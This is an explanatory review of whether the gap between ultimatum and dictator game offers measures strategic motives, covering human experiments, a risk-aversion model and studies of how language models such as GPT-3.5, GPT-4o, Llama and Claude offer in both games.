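Individual behaviour is a harder test. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2006) had the same people play several games. They estimated β for 61 of them from a modified dictator game, in which people chose between keeping all 20 units of money and various equal payments. Excluding two people who offered more than half in the ultimatum game, 33 had a β above 0.5 and should have offered half in that game whatever they believed. The total was close to this prediction, with 29 people offering half, but only 18 of them were among the 33. The other 11 were among the 26 people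 with a lower β.

The lower group may have had good reasons for its offers. Given how the responders behaved, even a selfish proposer did best by offering half, which earned 10 units for certain. Offers of 8 or 9 earned about 9.6 on average, and offers of 6 or 7 earned 9.0. These payoffs are so close that a slightly different belief about the responders or a mild dislike of risk could change the offer, so Blanco and colleagues did not try to infer anyone's β from an ultimatum offer.

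### Asking proposers what they expect

Bellemare and colleagues dealt with the problem by asking proposers directly about their beliefs. The 377 ultimatum proposers divided 10 euros and then estimated how many out of 100 people would accept each possible offer. Another 260 people played the dictator game. The researchers estimated preferences from the ultimatum game alone and predicted the dictator offers by setting the chance of acceptance to 1, as in the model.

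The prediction was fairly good. It identified the most common dictator offer, 45 percent (the experiment did not allow an exact equal split), but underestimated how many people would choose it. When the researchers instead assumed that proposers knew the true acceptance rates, they predicted that 67 percent of dictators would give nothing and almost nobody would give 45 percent, which was far from what happened. But stated beliefs depended on the wording of the question, as proposers expected fewer acceptances when asked about accepting than when asked about rejecting.

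Bellemare and colleagues used their estimates of preferences and beliefs to simulate the offers of four groups of men without jobs, differing in age and education. All four groups made mostly near-equal offers in the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, the young and highly educated men gave the least. Their near-equal ultimatum offers were mainly strategic, while the older and less educated men made similar offers because they disliked having more than the other player.

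## What must be true for the gap to isolate strategy?

Researchers who read the gap as the strategic part of an ultimatum offer rely on four assumptions:

1. The two games differ only in the veto.
2. The proposer has the same preference for fairness in both.
3. Dictator offers reflect that preference, and not politeness, weak anonymity or a wish to look good in front of the experimenter.
4. Proposers offer more in the ultimatum game because they expect responders to reject low offers.

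Human experiments support the overall inference fairly well, but each assumption has run into trouble.

### Removing the power to punish

Bolton and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by the economists Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick, one of the most direct tests of whether proposers are generous because responders can punish them or because the experimenter is watching. In each of three groups, ten proposers divided $4 ten times, with a new responder each time. They chose between an equal split and an unequal one that gave the responder between $0.20 and $1.80, depending on the round.

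One group played the ultimatum game with these options. A second group played it under a procedure that hid each person's choices from the experimenter. A third played an "impunity game", in which a responder who refused an unequal split lost their own share but the proposer still got paid.

Bolton and Zwick counted how often a pair behaved as purely selfish players should, with the proposer choosing the unequal split and the responder accepting it. Over the last five rounds, this happened in 30 percent of the ordinary ultimatum games, 46 percent of the secret ones and 100 percent of the impunity games. Removing the responder's power to punish raised the rate far more than secrecy did.

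The 100 percent figure probably exaggerates how selfish these proposers were. Over the ten rounds, the unequal splits already gave responders a quarter of the money, and Bolton and colleagues later found that dictators seem to decide how much to give over a whole session, not game by game. Refusing an equal split in the impunity game also still left both players with nothing. Greiner's *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games* replicated the game and found that almost nobody refuses an equal split, but proposers behave as if many would. Some proposers may therefore have chosen the unequal split because it was safe.

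Brain studies also suggest that people give for different reasons with and without a threat. In *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance*, Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues (2007) scanned people when they could be punished for breaking a fairness norm and when they could not. Those who became much fairer under the threat showed more activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, two regions at the front of the brain. People with Machiavellian traits, such as a willingness to manipulate others, also showed more activity in the orbitofrontal region.

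Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing Social Norm Compliance with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation*, altered brain activity by passing a weak electric current through the right lateral prefrontal cortex. The stimulation changed voluntary fairness and fairness under threat in opposite directions. In a review of such studies, Sazhin and colleagues report that stimulating this area tends to raise ultimatum offers and lower dictator offers.

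This is good evidence that the two kinds of giving are partly separate, but it complicates the subtraction. If an ultimatum offer were a voluntary gift plus a fixed extra amount for safety, a smaller gift would mean a smaller offer. The current did not change what people thought the norm required or what punishment they expected, so it presumably changed how much weight they gave the threat.

### Does the veto change anything else?

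Scientific American's *Why the Brain Follows the Rules*, a commentary on the Spitzer study, points out that the power to punish also changes the relationship between the players. Once the second player has this power, it is no longer acceptable for the first to keep everything, and some of the brain activity could reflect this shift in status. By the same logic, an ultimatum proposer who isn't worried about rejection might still offer more because a person with a veto seems entitled to more.

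The impunity game provides partial evidence that a right to refuse doesn't raise offers much unless refusing can hurt the proposer. Responders could refuse an offer, as in the ultimatum game, but refusing didn't hurt the proposer, and proposers gave them no more than the rules required.

In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, Shor (2009) let proposers choose whether to divide $10 in a dictator game or an ultimatum game. A proposer who wants money should choose the dictator game, and so should one who wants a fair division, since a dictator can impose any division. Nevertheless, 59 of the 106 proposers (56 percent) chose the ultimatum game, which gave the other player a veto. Shor concludes that people value giving others a voice in the decision.

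For most of these proposers, however, giving the responder a veto carried little risk. Students who chose the ultimatum game offered 49 percent on average, and online participants who chose it offered 53 percent. Responders rarely reject such offers. When Shor replaced the dictator game with a guaranteed $8 for each player, only 10 percent still chose the ultimatum game.

In another version, proposers could keep the whole $10 and nobody else would ever hear about the experiment. 56 percent still played the ultimatum game, but that was their only way to share anything. In a third version, the alternative was an even split, paid to the other player without explanation, and 32 percent still chose to face a veto. This is the clearest evidence that some proposers prefer to give the other player a voice.

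Shor's proposers who chose to be dictators gave more than proposers in an ordinary dictator game. Students gave 34.6 percent, compared with 26.6 percent in the ordinary game, and online participants gave 40.5 percent, compared with 28.7 percent. One would expect the reverse if the most generous people had picked the ultimatum game. The gap between ordinary ultimatum offers and dictator offers would be about 4 points for students who chose to be dictators and 12 points for students who had no choice.

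This problem doesn't arise in most experiments, because the researcher sets the rules, but a milder version affects studies in which the same people play both games. Shor had some dictators read the ultimatum rules first, and they gave 32.0 percent. Others also had to write down what they would have offered in the ultimatum game, and they gave 37.7 percent. The groups were small (about 15 proposers each), and only the second increase was statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that thinking about the veto can raise dictator offers and make the gap look smaller than it would be between separate groups.

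### The same fairness in both games

*What's in a Name?* (Charness and Gneezy, 2000) tested whether people become more generous when they know a little about the other player. Proposers at Tilburg University played with students at the University of Amsterdam. Half of the proposers knew the other player's surname, and each version of each game had 30 pairs. The table gives the average offers and the strategic share in percent, and the gap in percentage points.

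| | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Gap | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 18.3 | 43.2 | 24.9 | 58 |
| Surname | 27.2 | 45.3 | 18.1 | 40 |

Knowing the other player's surname raised dictator offers by about half but had no significant effect on ultimatum offers. Charness and Gneezy think that strategic considerations crowd out generosity in the ultimatum game. If they are right, a dictator offer doesn't measure how much of an ultimatum offer comes from fairness, because the generous impulse is weaker when the other player can reject the offer.

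But a proposer with the same preference in both games could produce the same pattern. In the choice model, a proposer whose preferred gift is below the safe offer makes the safe offer in the ultimatum game. Suppose the safe offer is 45 percent and a surname raises the preferred gift from 20 to 30 percent. The dictator offer rises by 10 points, but the ultimatum offer stays at 45 percent because a lower offer would risk rejection. The ultimatum offer therefore doesn't show that the proposer has become more generous in both games.

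Shor's personality surveys are harder to explain by a single preference across both games. One scale measured "formalism", how much people judge actions by accepted rules, and another measured "utilitarianism", how much they judge them by outcomes. In the dictator game, formalists gave more than twice as much as others, roughly $3.90 against $1.70, while utilitarianism made little difference. In the ultimatum game, utilitarians offered about $1.10 more than others, and formalism hardly mattered. Shor questions whether the dictator game is a suitable control, arguing that the two games bring out different ideas of fairness.

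The threat of rejection could again explain why formalism mattered less in the ultimatum game, but not why utilitarianism mattered only there. That may be because the utilitarian scale partly measures a practical interest in getting the deal accepted, since it is based on the assumption that people who care about outcomes value effectiveness. Participants also completed the surveys after making their decisions, so some may have described themselves in ways that fit what they had just done.

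Models that assume one set of preferences for both games have done fairly well. The economist Julio Rotemberg showed that a single model with different types of people can account for the results of both games, including the large number of equal splits. Bellemare and colleagues also predicted dictator offers fairly well from ultimatum play. These findings don't prove that people apply the same idea of fairness in both games, but one idea may be enough to explain their behaviour.

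### What dictator offers reflect

Dictator offers are probably not a pure measure of how much someone wants to share if a surname can raise them by half. The economist John List changed the options instead, in an experiment that Capraro and colleagues review. Dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and about 70 percent of dictators gave something, often $2.50. List then let another group either give money or take $1 from the recipient. Only 20 percent took the dollar, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and the most common choice was to give nothing, which no longer looks like the meanest choice when taking is possible.

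Some people also share only because the situation puts them on the spot. Capraro and colleagues cite a study in which some dictators paid $1 to leave the game. They would have earned a dollar more by staying and keeping everything, so they were presumably avoiding an awkward choice.

A sense of ownership matters too. Hoffman and colleagues suspected that when instructions describe the money as "provisionally allocated" to a pair, dictators feel that it belongs partly to the other player. Presenting the game as a sale in which the seller names the price made no significant difference by itself. But when dictators had earned the seller's role by doing well in a quiz, they gave less, and their gifts were statistically hard to distinguish from those in the private-envelope experiment.

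But a third of the dictators in that experiment still gave something, so social pressure can't explain all of the giving. Some of its effect may also cancel out in the subtraction. A person who is polite to strangers is presumably polite in both games, and if politeness adds 5 points to each offer, the gap doesn't change.

Politeness cancels out of the gap only if it raises both offers equally. If a proposer's ultimatum offer depends on the threat of rejection, politeness raises only the dictator offer. The gap then shrinks, and the part that researchers attribute to fairness includes some politeness.

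### Fear of rejection

In *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game* (2018), Inaba, Inoue and colleagues tested whether expected rejection explains the higher offers in the ultimatum game. They had 121 Japanese students divide 1,000 yen, about $8.50, in several games. The average offer was 27.1 percent in the dictator game and 40.3 percent in the ultimatum game.

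The students then played an ultimatum game in which a lottery replaced half of the proposals, and responders couldn't tell whether a low offer came from a person or from the lottery. On average, the smallest offer responders would accept fell from 26.4 percent to 18.2 percent. Proposers anticipated this change. On average, they expected 31 percent of people to reject an offer of 20 percent, down from 45 percent in the ordinary game. They also lowered their own offers, to 35.5 percent.

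The individual answers, however, did not fit a strategic explanation. Proposers who expected a larger fall in rejections did not cut their offers more than others did, and the correlation between the two changes was 0.01. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the lower offers did not come from recalculating the risk of rejection. They think proposers felt less inclined to give when the responder could not be sure who was to blame for a low offer.

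This result calls for caution because the students stated their expectations after all the games, earned nothing for accuracy, and all played the games in the same order. The question also covered only offers of 20 percent, whereas a proposer deciding between 30 and 40 percent needs to know how many people would reject 30. In the ordinary ultimatum game, students who expected more rejections did make higher offers (correlation 0.38). Shor likewise found that people who scored higher on one part of a Machiavellianism scale offered more in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, which fits a strategic motive.

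Proposers also often offer more than they think they need to, which Camerer attributes partly to altruism. But proposers who dislike risk can also offer more than the amount that would earn them the most money on average.

### How risk aversion widens the gap

A dictator knows exactly what each choice will pay, but a proposer in the ultimatum game risks rejection. A proposer who dislikes risk will therefore offer more to make rejection less likely, which widens the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers.

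Consider a proposer who cares only about money. Suppose that keeping a share *k* of the total is worth *k*^*r* to this proposer. If *r* is 1, the proposer is indifferent to risk and wants only the highest average income. A smaller *r* means a stronger dislike of risk. Suppose also that the proposer expects the responder to accept an offer *x* with probability √(2*x*), which reaches certainty at an equal split. In the ultimatum game, the proposer maximises

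√(2*x*) × (1 − *x*)^*r*

A slightly higher offer makes acceptance more likely but leaves less to keep. The proposer raises the offer until the proportional gain in the chance of acceptance equals the proportional loss in the value of the money kept:

1/(2*x*) = *r*/(1 − *x*)

This gives *x* = 1/(1 + 2*r*) for any *r* between 0.5 and 1. In the dictator game, the same proposer maximises (1 − *x*)^*r* and gives nothing, whatever *r* is. The table shows amounts as percentages of the total and the gap in percentage points.

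| Attitude to risk | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Chance of acceptance | Average income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (*r* = 1) | 0 | 33 | 82 | 54.4 | 33 |
| Somewhat averse (*r* = 0.75) | 0 | 40 | 89 | 53.7 | 40 |
| More averse (*r* = 0.5) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50.0 | 50 |

All three proposers are equally selfish and have the same beliefs about the responder, yet the gap ranges from 33 to 50 points. The most cautious one offers half, 17 points more than the offer that would maximise its average income. An experimenter who knew the true acceptance rates might mistake those 17 points for generosity.

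Risk aversion can't explain every generous offer. A proposer who is certain that a responder would accept 30 percent avoids no risk by offering 40, though few proposers can be that certain about a stranger.

Risk aversion doesn't undermine the claim that proposers fear rejection, because the extra money is still a response to the threat. But it makes the size of the gap harder to interpret, since a more cautious group can have a larger gap for that reason alone. Experimenters can therefore measure attitudes to risk separately. In *Behavioral Mechanism Design as a Benchmark for Experimental Studies*, Levine fitted a model to data on risk aversion and dictator giving, and without refitting, it explained the results of fifteen other experiments well, including ultimatum games.

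### Groups and single players

If an experimenter randomly assigns people to the two games and changes only the veto, the gap between the average offers measures how much the veto raised offers in that group and setting, whatever people's reasons for giving. This holds even if dictators were only being polite or proposers misjudged the responders. Researchers need the other assumptions to call the gap "strategic" and the rest of the offer "fair".

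The gap is a weaker guide to one person's motives. In a study of brain activity, Gianotti, Nash and colleagues distinguish people who are reliably fair, fair to avoid sanctions, or reliably unfair. Only those who are fair to avoid sanctions should have a large gap, so the gap can't separate the reliably fair from the reliably unfair.

A person's gap can also be large mainly because they give little in the dictator game, rather than because they respond strongly to the threat of rejection. Inaba and colleagues tested how well students resist a first impulse by giving them three puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. High scorers gave less in the dictator game, while the link with ultimatum offers was weaker and not statistically significant. Their gaps tended to be larger mainly because they gave less as dictators. An experimenter would need both offers, the person's beliefs about the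 responder and some measure of their attitude to risk to tell such a person from one who is unusually afraid of rejection.

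## Which language models have offered about half in both games?

Few researchers have tested the same language model in both games and published both averages. Outside the ten-model test by Polachek and colleagues, GPT-4o comes closest to a documented case of offering about half in both. It gave exactly half every time as a dictator, and its ultimatum offers did not differ significantly from people's. Several other models have offered about half in one of the two games. In the largest study, however, GPT-3.5 recommended giving almost two-thirds of the money in the dictator game and only about 41 percent in the ultimatum game.

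### Early results with ChatGPT

Results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since replaced the models. The best known come from *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which compared ChatGPT with people in a series of economic games. ChatGPT tended towards near-equal splits. Zhang and colleagues measured giving of 46.4 percent in the dictator game, well above the human average, and they list the 2024 study among several in which models gave about as much.

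Other early experiments got different results on how generous the models were. Johnson and Obradovich found that text-davinci-003, an early version of GPT-3.5, gave about as much in the dictator game as people do. Brookins and DeBacker found that gpt-3.5-turbo, a later version, gave more than people do.

Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, tested text-davinci-003 in both games, but asked it for advice instead of a decision. Each prompt described the game from the viewpoint of a player with 10 euros who wanted to know how much to send. They asked for advice partly because people ask chatbots for it, and partly because they doubted that the model could answer for itself. They decided in advance to interpret a significantly higher recommendation in the ultimatum game as a response to the risk of rejection.

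They used three temperatures, and most of the prompts gave the player's age group and gender. They got about 30,000 usable answers per game. On average, the model recommended sending 6.44 euros in the dictator game and 4.13 euros in the ultimatum game, a gap of −23 percentage points. The gap was negative at every temperature and across age groups and genders. It shrank from −27 points at the lowest temperature to −19 at the highest, probably because more random answers move both averages towards the middle of the scale.

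With this many answers, chance can't explain the negative gap, so the model probably responded differently to the same division in the two games. Schmidt and colleagues speculate that it treated the dictator game as an occasion for kindness and the ultimatum game as a competition.

The amount the model recommended giving in the dictator game also depended on details that should not have lowered it. In one version, the recipient had earlier given the player between 1 and 10 euros. The model recommended sending more after larger gifts, but after a small gift it recommended less than in the standard game, where the recipient had given nothing. The 64 percent is therefore hardly a stable measure of the model's generosity. The same model gave far less when it played the game itself in Johnson and Obradovich's experiment.

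### A rejected proposer who keeps the money

Schmidt and colleagues also gave the model comprehension questions like those that human participants often answer before an experiment. It answered the questions about the dictator game correctly all ten times. For the ultimatum game, the researchers asked how much money person A would have if A offered person B 2 euros and B rejected the offer. The right answer is nothing, but the model consistently answered 10 euros.

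If a rejected proposer really kept the money, there would be no threat. An accepted offer of 2 euros would leave the proposer with 8 euros, and a rejected one would leave the full 10. For an offer of *x* euros that the responder accepts with probability *p*(*x*), the proposer's average income would be

*p*(*x*) × (10 − *x*) + (1 − *p*(*x*)) × 10 = 10 − *p*(*x*) × *x*

If proposers kept their share whatever the responder did, one who cared only about money would do best by offering nothing. In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose offer is rejected gets nothing, so a higher offer can raise the proposer's expected earnings by making acceptance more likely.

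The model's ultimatum advice averaged 4.13 euros, which resembles a sensible human offer. It is hard to interpret this as caution about rejection, because under the model's reading of the rules, a rejected proposer keeps 10 euros and so loses nothing.

However, the mistake doesn't explain why the model recommended less in the ultimatum game. An adviser who wants the other player to get a fair share, and who believes that a rejected proposer keeps everything, still gains nothing by recommending less than the dictator gift, because the other player gets something only by accepting. The gap should again be zero or more.

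It is also uncertain whether the model applied this mistaken rule when it gave advice. When Schmidt and colleagues asked how much B, the responder, would have after accepting 2 euros, the model answered 7 euros in eight cases out of ten. It was also wrong every time about what B would have after a rejection. These answers look more like general confusion than one consistent misunderstanding. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the model did not fully distinguish the two games, since 10 euros would have been correct in the dictator game. That explanation doesn't quite fit the answer, because a dictator who sends 2 euros has 8 left.

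When the model advised responders at the lowest temperature, it almost never recommended rejecting an offer, even one of 1 euro out of 10. At the highest temperature, the rate of recommended rejections seldom exceeded 10 percent. A proposer who expected responders to follow this advice could safely offer very little.

### Four models compared with people

Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the tasks from Mei and colleagues' study to four more recent models and compared the answers with the human data from that study. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model gave 100 valid answers per game at its default temperature.

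The prompts for the two games were closely matched. Both called the model a helpful assistant, invited it to play a game and asked it to divide $100 with another player. Both also included an example in which the proposer keeps $60 and gives $40. In the ultimatum version, the responder accepts. This may make the gap between dictator and ultimatum offers harder to measure, because the example shows a proposer worried about rejection that $40 can be enough.

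GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 answers in the dictator game rather than copying the example. DeepSeek and Qwen also gave significantly more than people, while Llama did not. In the ultimatum game, only Qwen offered significantly more than people. Wang and colleagues show the full distributions in a chart but do not state the average offers, so readers can't calculate exact gaps from the text.

GPT-4o always gave half as a dictator, so the gap between its ultimatum and dictator offers could be positive only if it offered more than half in the ultimatum game. If the people it was compared with made typical ultimatum offers of 40 to 50 percent, GPT-4o's gap was probably close to zero or slightly negative. DeepSeek gave more than people in the dictator game but not clearly more in the ultimatum game, which suggests that its gap was smaller than theirs. Qwen offered more than people in both games,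 so its gap could have been larger or smaller than theirs.

GPT-4o behaved very differently as a responder, saying in all 100 cases that the smallest amount it would accept was $1, which is close to the textbook answer. If it had expected other responders to do the same, it would have had no strategic reason to offer more than $1.

Results for the same Llama model can vary widely between studies. Using a neutral prompt, Zhang and colleagues found that it gave an average of 46.4 percent in the dictator game, far above the usual human average. Yet Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between Llama and people. The studies used different prompts and calculated the average differently. Llama's answers also varied much more than GPT-4o's, which makes a difference from people harder to detect.

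Adding one word to the prompt moved Llama away from half. It gave 22.1 percent when Zhang and colleagues told it that it was a selfish decision maker, and 49.1 percent when they called it generous, which was barely more than it gave with no description.

They then recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the selfish and generous prompts. They used this difference as a "steering vector", which they could add to or subtract from the model's activity while it answered a neutral prompt. Adding it raised the dictator offer and subtracting it lowered the offer. The same vector, derived only from the dictator game, also raised and lowered the ultimatum offer. Llama therefore seems to rely on some of the same internal features in both games, which fits the assumption that one preference for fairness influences both offers. The test doesn't show whether the model also takes the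 veto into account. Zhang and colleagues present the ultimatum offers only in a chart, so this study doesn't give an exact gap between the two offers either.

### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including dictator and ultimatum games with 100 tokens to divide. The newest models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's six Claude models offered 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game. OpenAI's newest models offered less.

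Affonso does not list dictator offers by model in the paper or its supplement, and gives ultimatum offers only as this range for the Anthropic models. The trial data are public and include the share offered in each game, so other researchers could calculate the gaps.

Such gaps would not be directly comparable with those from one-shot experiments. Most of the games run for ten rounds with the same partner, and Affonso does not list the fairness games among the exceptions. The prompt includes the number of rounds and the history of play. In a repeated ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money has a reason to reject a low offer, because the next one may be better, so the threat of rejection is stronger than in a single game.

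Repetition can change the dictator game too. If the players take turns as dictator, a recipient can respond to a small gift by giving little in return, so the game no longer measures giving without consequences. Even if one player is always the dictator, the model's input includes its earlier gifts and it may repeat them, so offers from the same game are not independent observations.

The results for the most capable models also come from little data. Affonso had each pair of the 16 mostly cheaper models play every game five times. The nine frontier models played only against fixed computer strategies, and only once against each, so each model played just a handful of ten-round ultimatum games.

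Affonso's clearest evidence on how models behave when nobody can punish them comes from ten cooperation games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Players may cooperate in earlier rounds to avoid retaliation, which can't follow round 10, the final round. Moving from round 9 to round 10 is therefore loosely comparable to removing an ultimatum responder's veto. The table shows selected models' cooperation rates in those two rounds, in percent.

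| Model | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Three of the Claude models kept cooperating in more than half of the games. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds. GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models stopped almost completely, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at any point.

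Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But the experiment can't rule out another explanation Affonso gives, that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction (reasoning back from the last move) to cooperation. A small gap between dictator and ultimatum offers is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may value fairness or may just not be reasoning strategically.

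The Claude models reacted to what the other player had done. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner had defected. Its 57 percent cooperation rate in the last round may mostly reflect how many partners had cooperated in round 9, since some of the computer strategies defect often. A model that responds this strongly to past behaviour could still ignore that the game is about to end.

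Affonso found that models that frequently cooperate do not demand any less in bargaining games. We therefore can't assume that they give more as dictators, or use final-round cooperation in place of a dictator offer.

### Other studies that might have measured the gap

Some recent studies cover only one of the two games. Araujo and Uhlig studied the ultimatum game, varying the sum of money and whether the model faced a human or another AI. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested several recent models in the dictator game with different system prompts, the general instructions a model receives before the task. Comparing offers across these studies would not give a reliable gap between the two games, because the studies used different prompts and different sets of models.

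A project at LIRIS, a French computer science laboratory, comes closer. Its researchers asked models to act once as a dictator with $100 and repeated the request 30 times at a temperature of 0.7. They then tested models as proposers in the ultimatum game. The project notes present the results as plots, which show the spread of answers but are not precise enough to calculate the gap between dictator and ultimatum offers to within a few points.

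In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic human experiments for AI agents, including the six dictator and ultimatum conditions of Forsythe and colleagues. They ran ten models with several descriptions of the participant to imitate. Their main scores measure how well the agents reproduce human findings, not how much the agents offer.

One of these scores estimates the probability that the human data and the model data support the same conclusion. If *h* is the probability that an effect exists in people and *a* the probability that it exists in the model, the basic score is

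*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose the human data imply a 99 percent probability that the veto changes people's offers, but the model's nearly identical offers in the two games imply only a 5 percent probability that it changes the model's. The score is then 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.06. Liu and colleagues extended the formula so that an effect in the opposite direction also scores close to zero. A low score could therefore mean either that a model has no gap or that it has a negative one, like GPT-3.5's.

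Across the 12 experiments, the agents' answers matched people's only partly and inconsistently, and larger models were not reliably better. The agents' answers tended to form two clusters where human answers formed one, and an average offer can hide this difference.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes agents much simpler than language models that learn by trial and error, taking turns as proposer and responder in the ultimatum game. Each agent keeps one table per role that estimates how much each action will earn, and updates both tables after every round. Offers become fairer when the agents change their estimates slowly and give a lot of weight to future rewards.

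This shows that agents can develop fair ultimatum offers without being trained to be fair. But no published study seems to measure both dictator and ultimatum offers in such agents. An agent that learned only from its own earnings would probably give nothing in a one-shot dictator game, so its entire ultimatum offer would be strategic. It might give something if the players took turns, because the recipient could then retaliate.

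### How common are near-equal offers?

The table lists the studies that tested the same model in both games and reported at least one of the offers in words or numbers. The GPT-3.5 rows come from Schmidt and colleagues, the next four from Wang and colleagues, and the last two from Zhang and colleagues and from Affonso. Offers are in percent and the gap is in percentage points.

| Model | Answers per game | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Gap |
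|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all advice | about 30,000 | 64.4 | 41.3 | −23.1 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 0.5 | about 10,000 | 65.7 | 38.4 | −27.3 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1.0 | about 10,000 | 64.5 | 41.6 | −22.9 |
| GPT-3.5, temperature 1.5 | about 10,000 | 63.0 | 44.0 | −19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 50.0 | no clear difference from people | no exact figure |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | more than people | no clear difference from people | no exact figure |
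| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | more than people | more than people | no exact figure |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | no clear difference from people | no clear difference from people | no exact figure |
| Llama-3.1-8B, neutral prompt | calculated from probabilities | 46.4 | chart only | no exact figure |
| Six Claude models | ten-round games | no figure by model | 40 to 50 | no exact figure |

These studies do not support the general claim that language models offer about half in both games. Several chat models do give about half, or at least clearly more than people do, in a dictator game with a neutral prompt, and several make human-like offers in the ultimatum game. Together, these tendencies would produce a small gap, but the only exact gap in the table is large and negative, and it comes from an outdated model that was giving advice.

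Even for one model, the pattern may change with how the experimenter asks. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with a list of 21 amounts, answers changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons across the four models and five kinds of decision. Giving the model a persona, such as an age or an occupation, changed about 36 percent of the answers they compared. They did not report how these changes affected the gap between dictator and ultimatum offers.

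Near-equal offers may not carry over to a developer's next model either. In Affonso's cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 percent over several generations. Offers may not change in the same way, but a result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about its successors. Apart from the ten-model test, no published study seems to report one-shot offers in both games for any model released in 2026.

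## What happened when ten models played both games?

Of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, five offered more on average when the other player could reject the offer, and five offered less. The average differences ranged from about 16 percentage points more to about 30 points less. No model averaged close to half in both games, although GPT-5.1 offered about half in both at the smallest and largest stakes.

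### The experiment and its human benchmark

The models were four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1), two from Google (Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro), two from Anthropic (Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5), and one each from DeepSeek (R1) and Moonshot AI (Kimi K1.5). Polachek and colleagues collected the answers between February 2025 and January 2026. Each model divided 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 Indian rupees (the largest stake is about $2,400) and had either no savings or 493 rupees. The published averages pool the two wealth levels, which gives 300 answers per model for each stake in each game. GPT-3.5 gave many unusable answers, so some of its averages use as few as 181.

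Two of the model names in the paper may be wrong. Its list of identifiers, the codes that programs use to call a model, gives "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" for Opus 4.1 and "gpt-5-2025-08-07" for GPT-5.1. These codes appear to be for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This section keeps the names Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1 because the paper uses them in its results.

The instructions and human data come from *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011). They ran the ultimatum game in villages in northeast India to find out whether people still reject unfair offers when rejection is very expensive. Stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Because proposers rarely make very unfair offers, the instructions encouraged them to do so by pointing out that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero.

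Average offers were low, falling from 24.2 percent at 20 rupees to 17.4, 14.4 and 12.1 percent at the higher stakes. Responders were less likely to reject a given percentage offer when the stakes were high, and only one of the 24 responders at 20,000 rupees rejected an offer. A model that offers 20 percent under these instructions is therefore about as generous as the villagers, though the same offer would look stingy in an ordinary ultimatum game.

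The villagers never played the dictator game, so there is no human gap between dictator and ultimatum offers for these instructions. Polachek and colleagues give an average human ultimatum offer of 19 percent, but 201 of the 458 villagers who made offers played for 20 rupees and only 24 played for 20,000, while the models answered about equally often at each stake. If the four stakes count equally, the human average drops to 17 percent, and Opus, which Polachek and colleagues describe as matching people, looks slightly more generous than the villagers.

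### The gaps

Polachek and colleagues publish the average offer at each stake but not the gaps. The gaps and the five-stake averages in the next table are calculated here from their figures. Offers are in percent and gaps are in percentage points. The last five columns give the gap at each stake, with stakes in rupees.

| Model | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Average gap | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
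|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3.3 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 26.9 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 23.8 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1 | 45.3 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 29.9 | 15.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 15.4 | −5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
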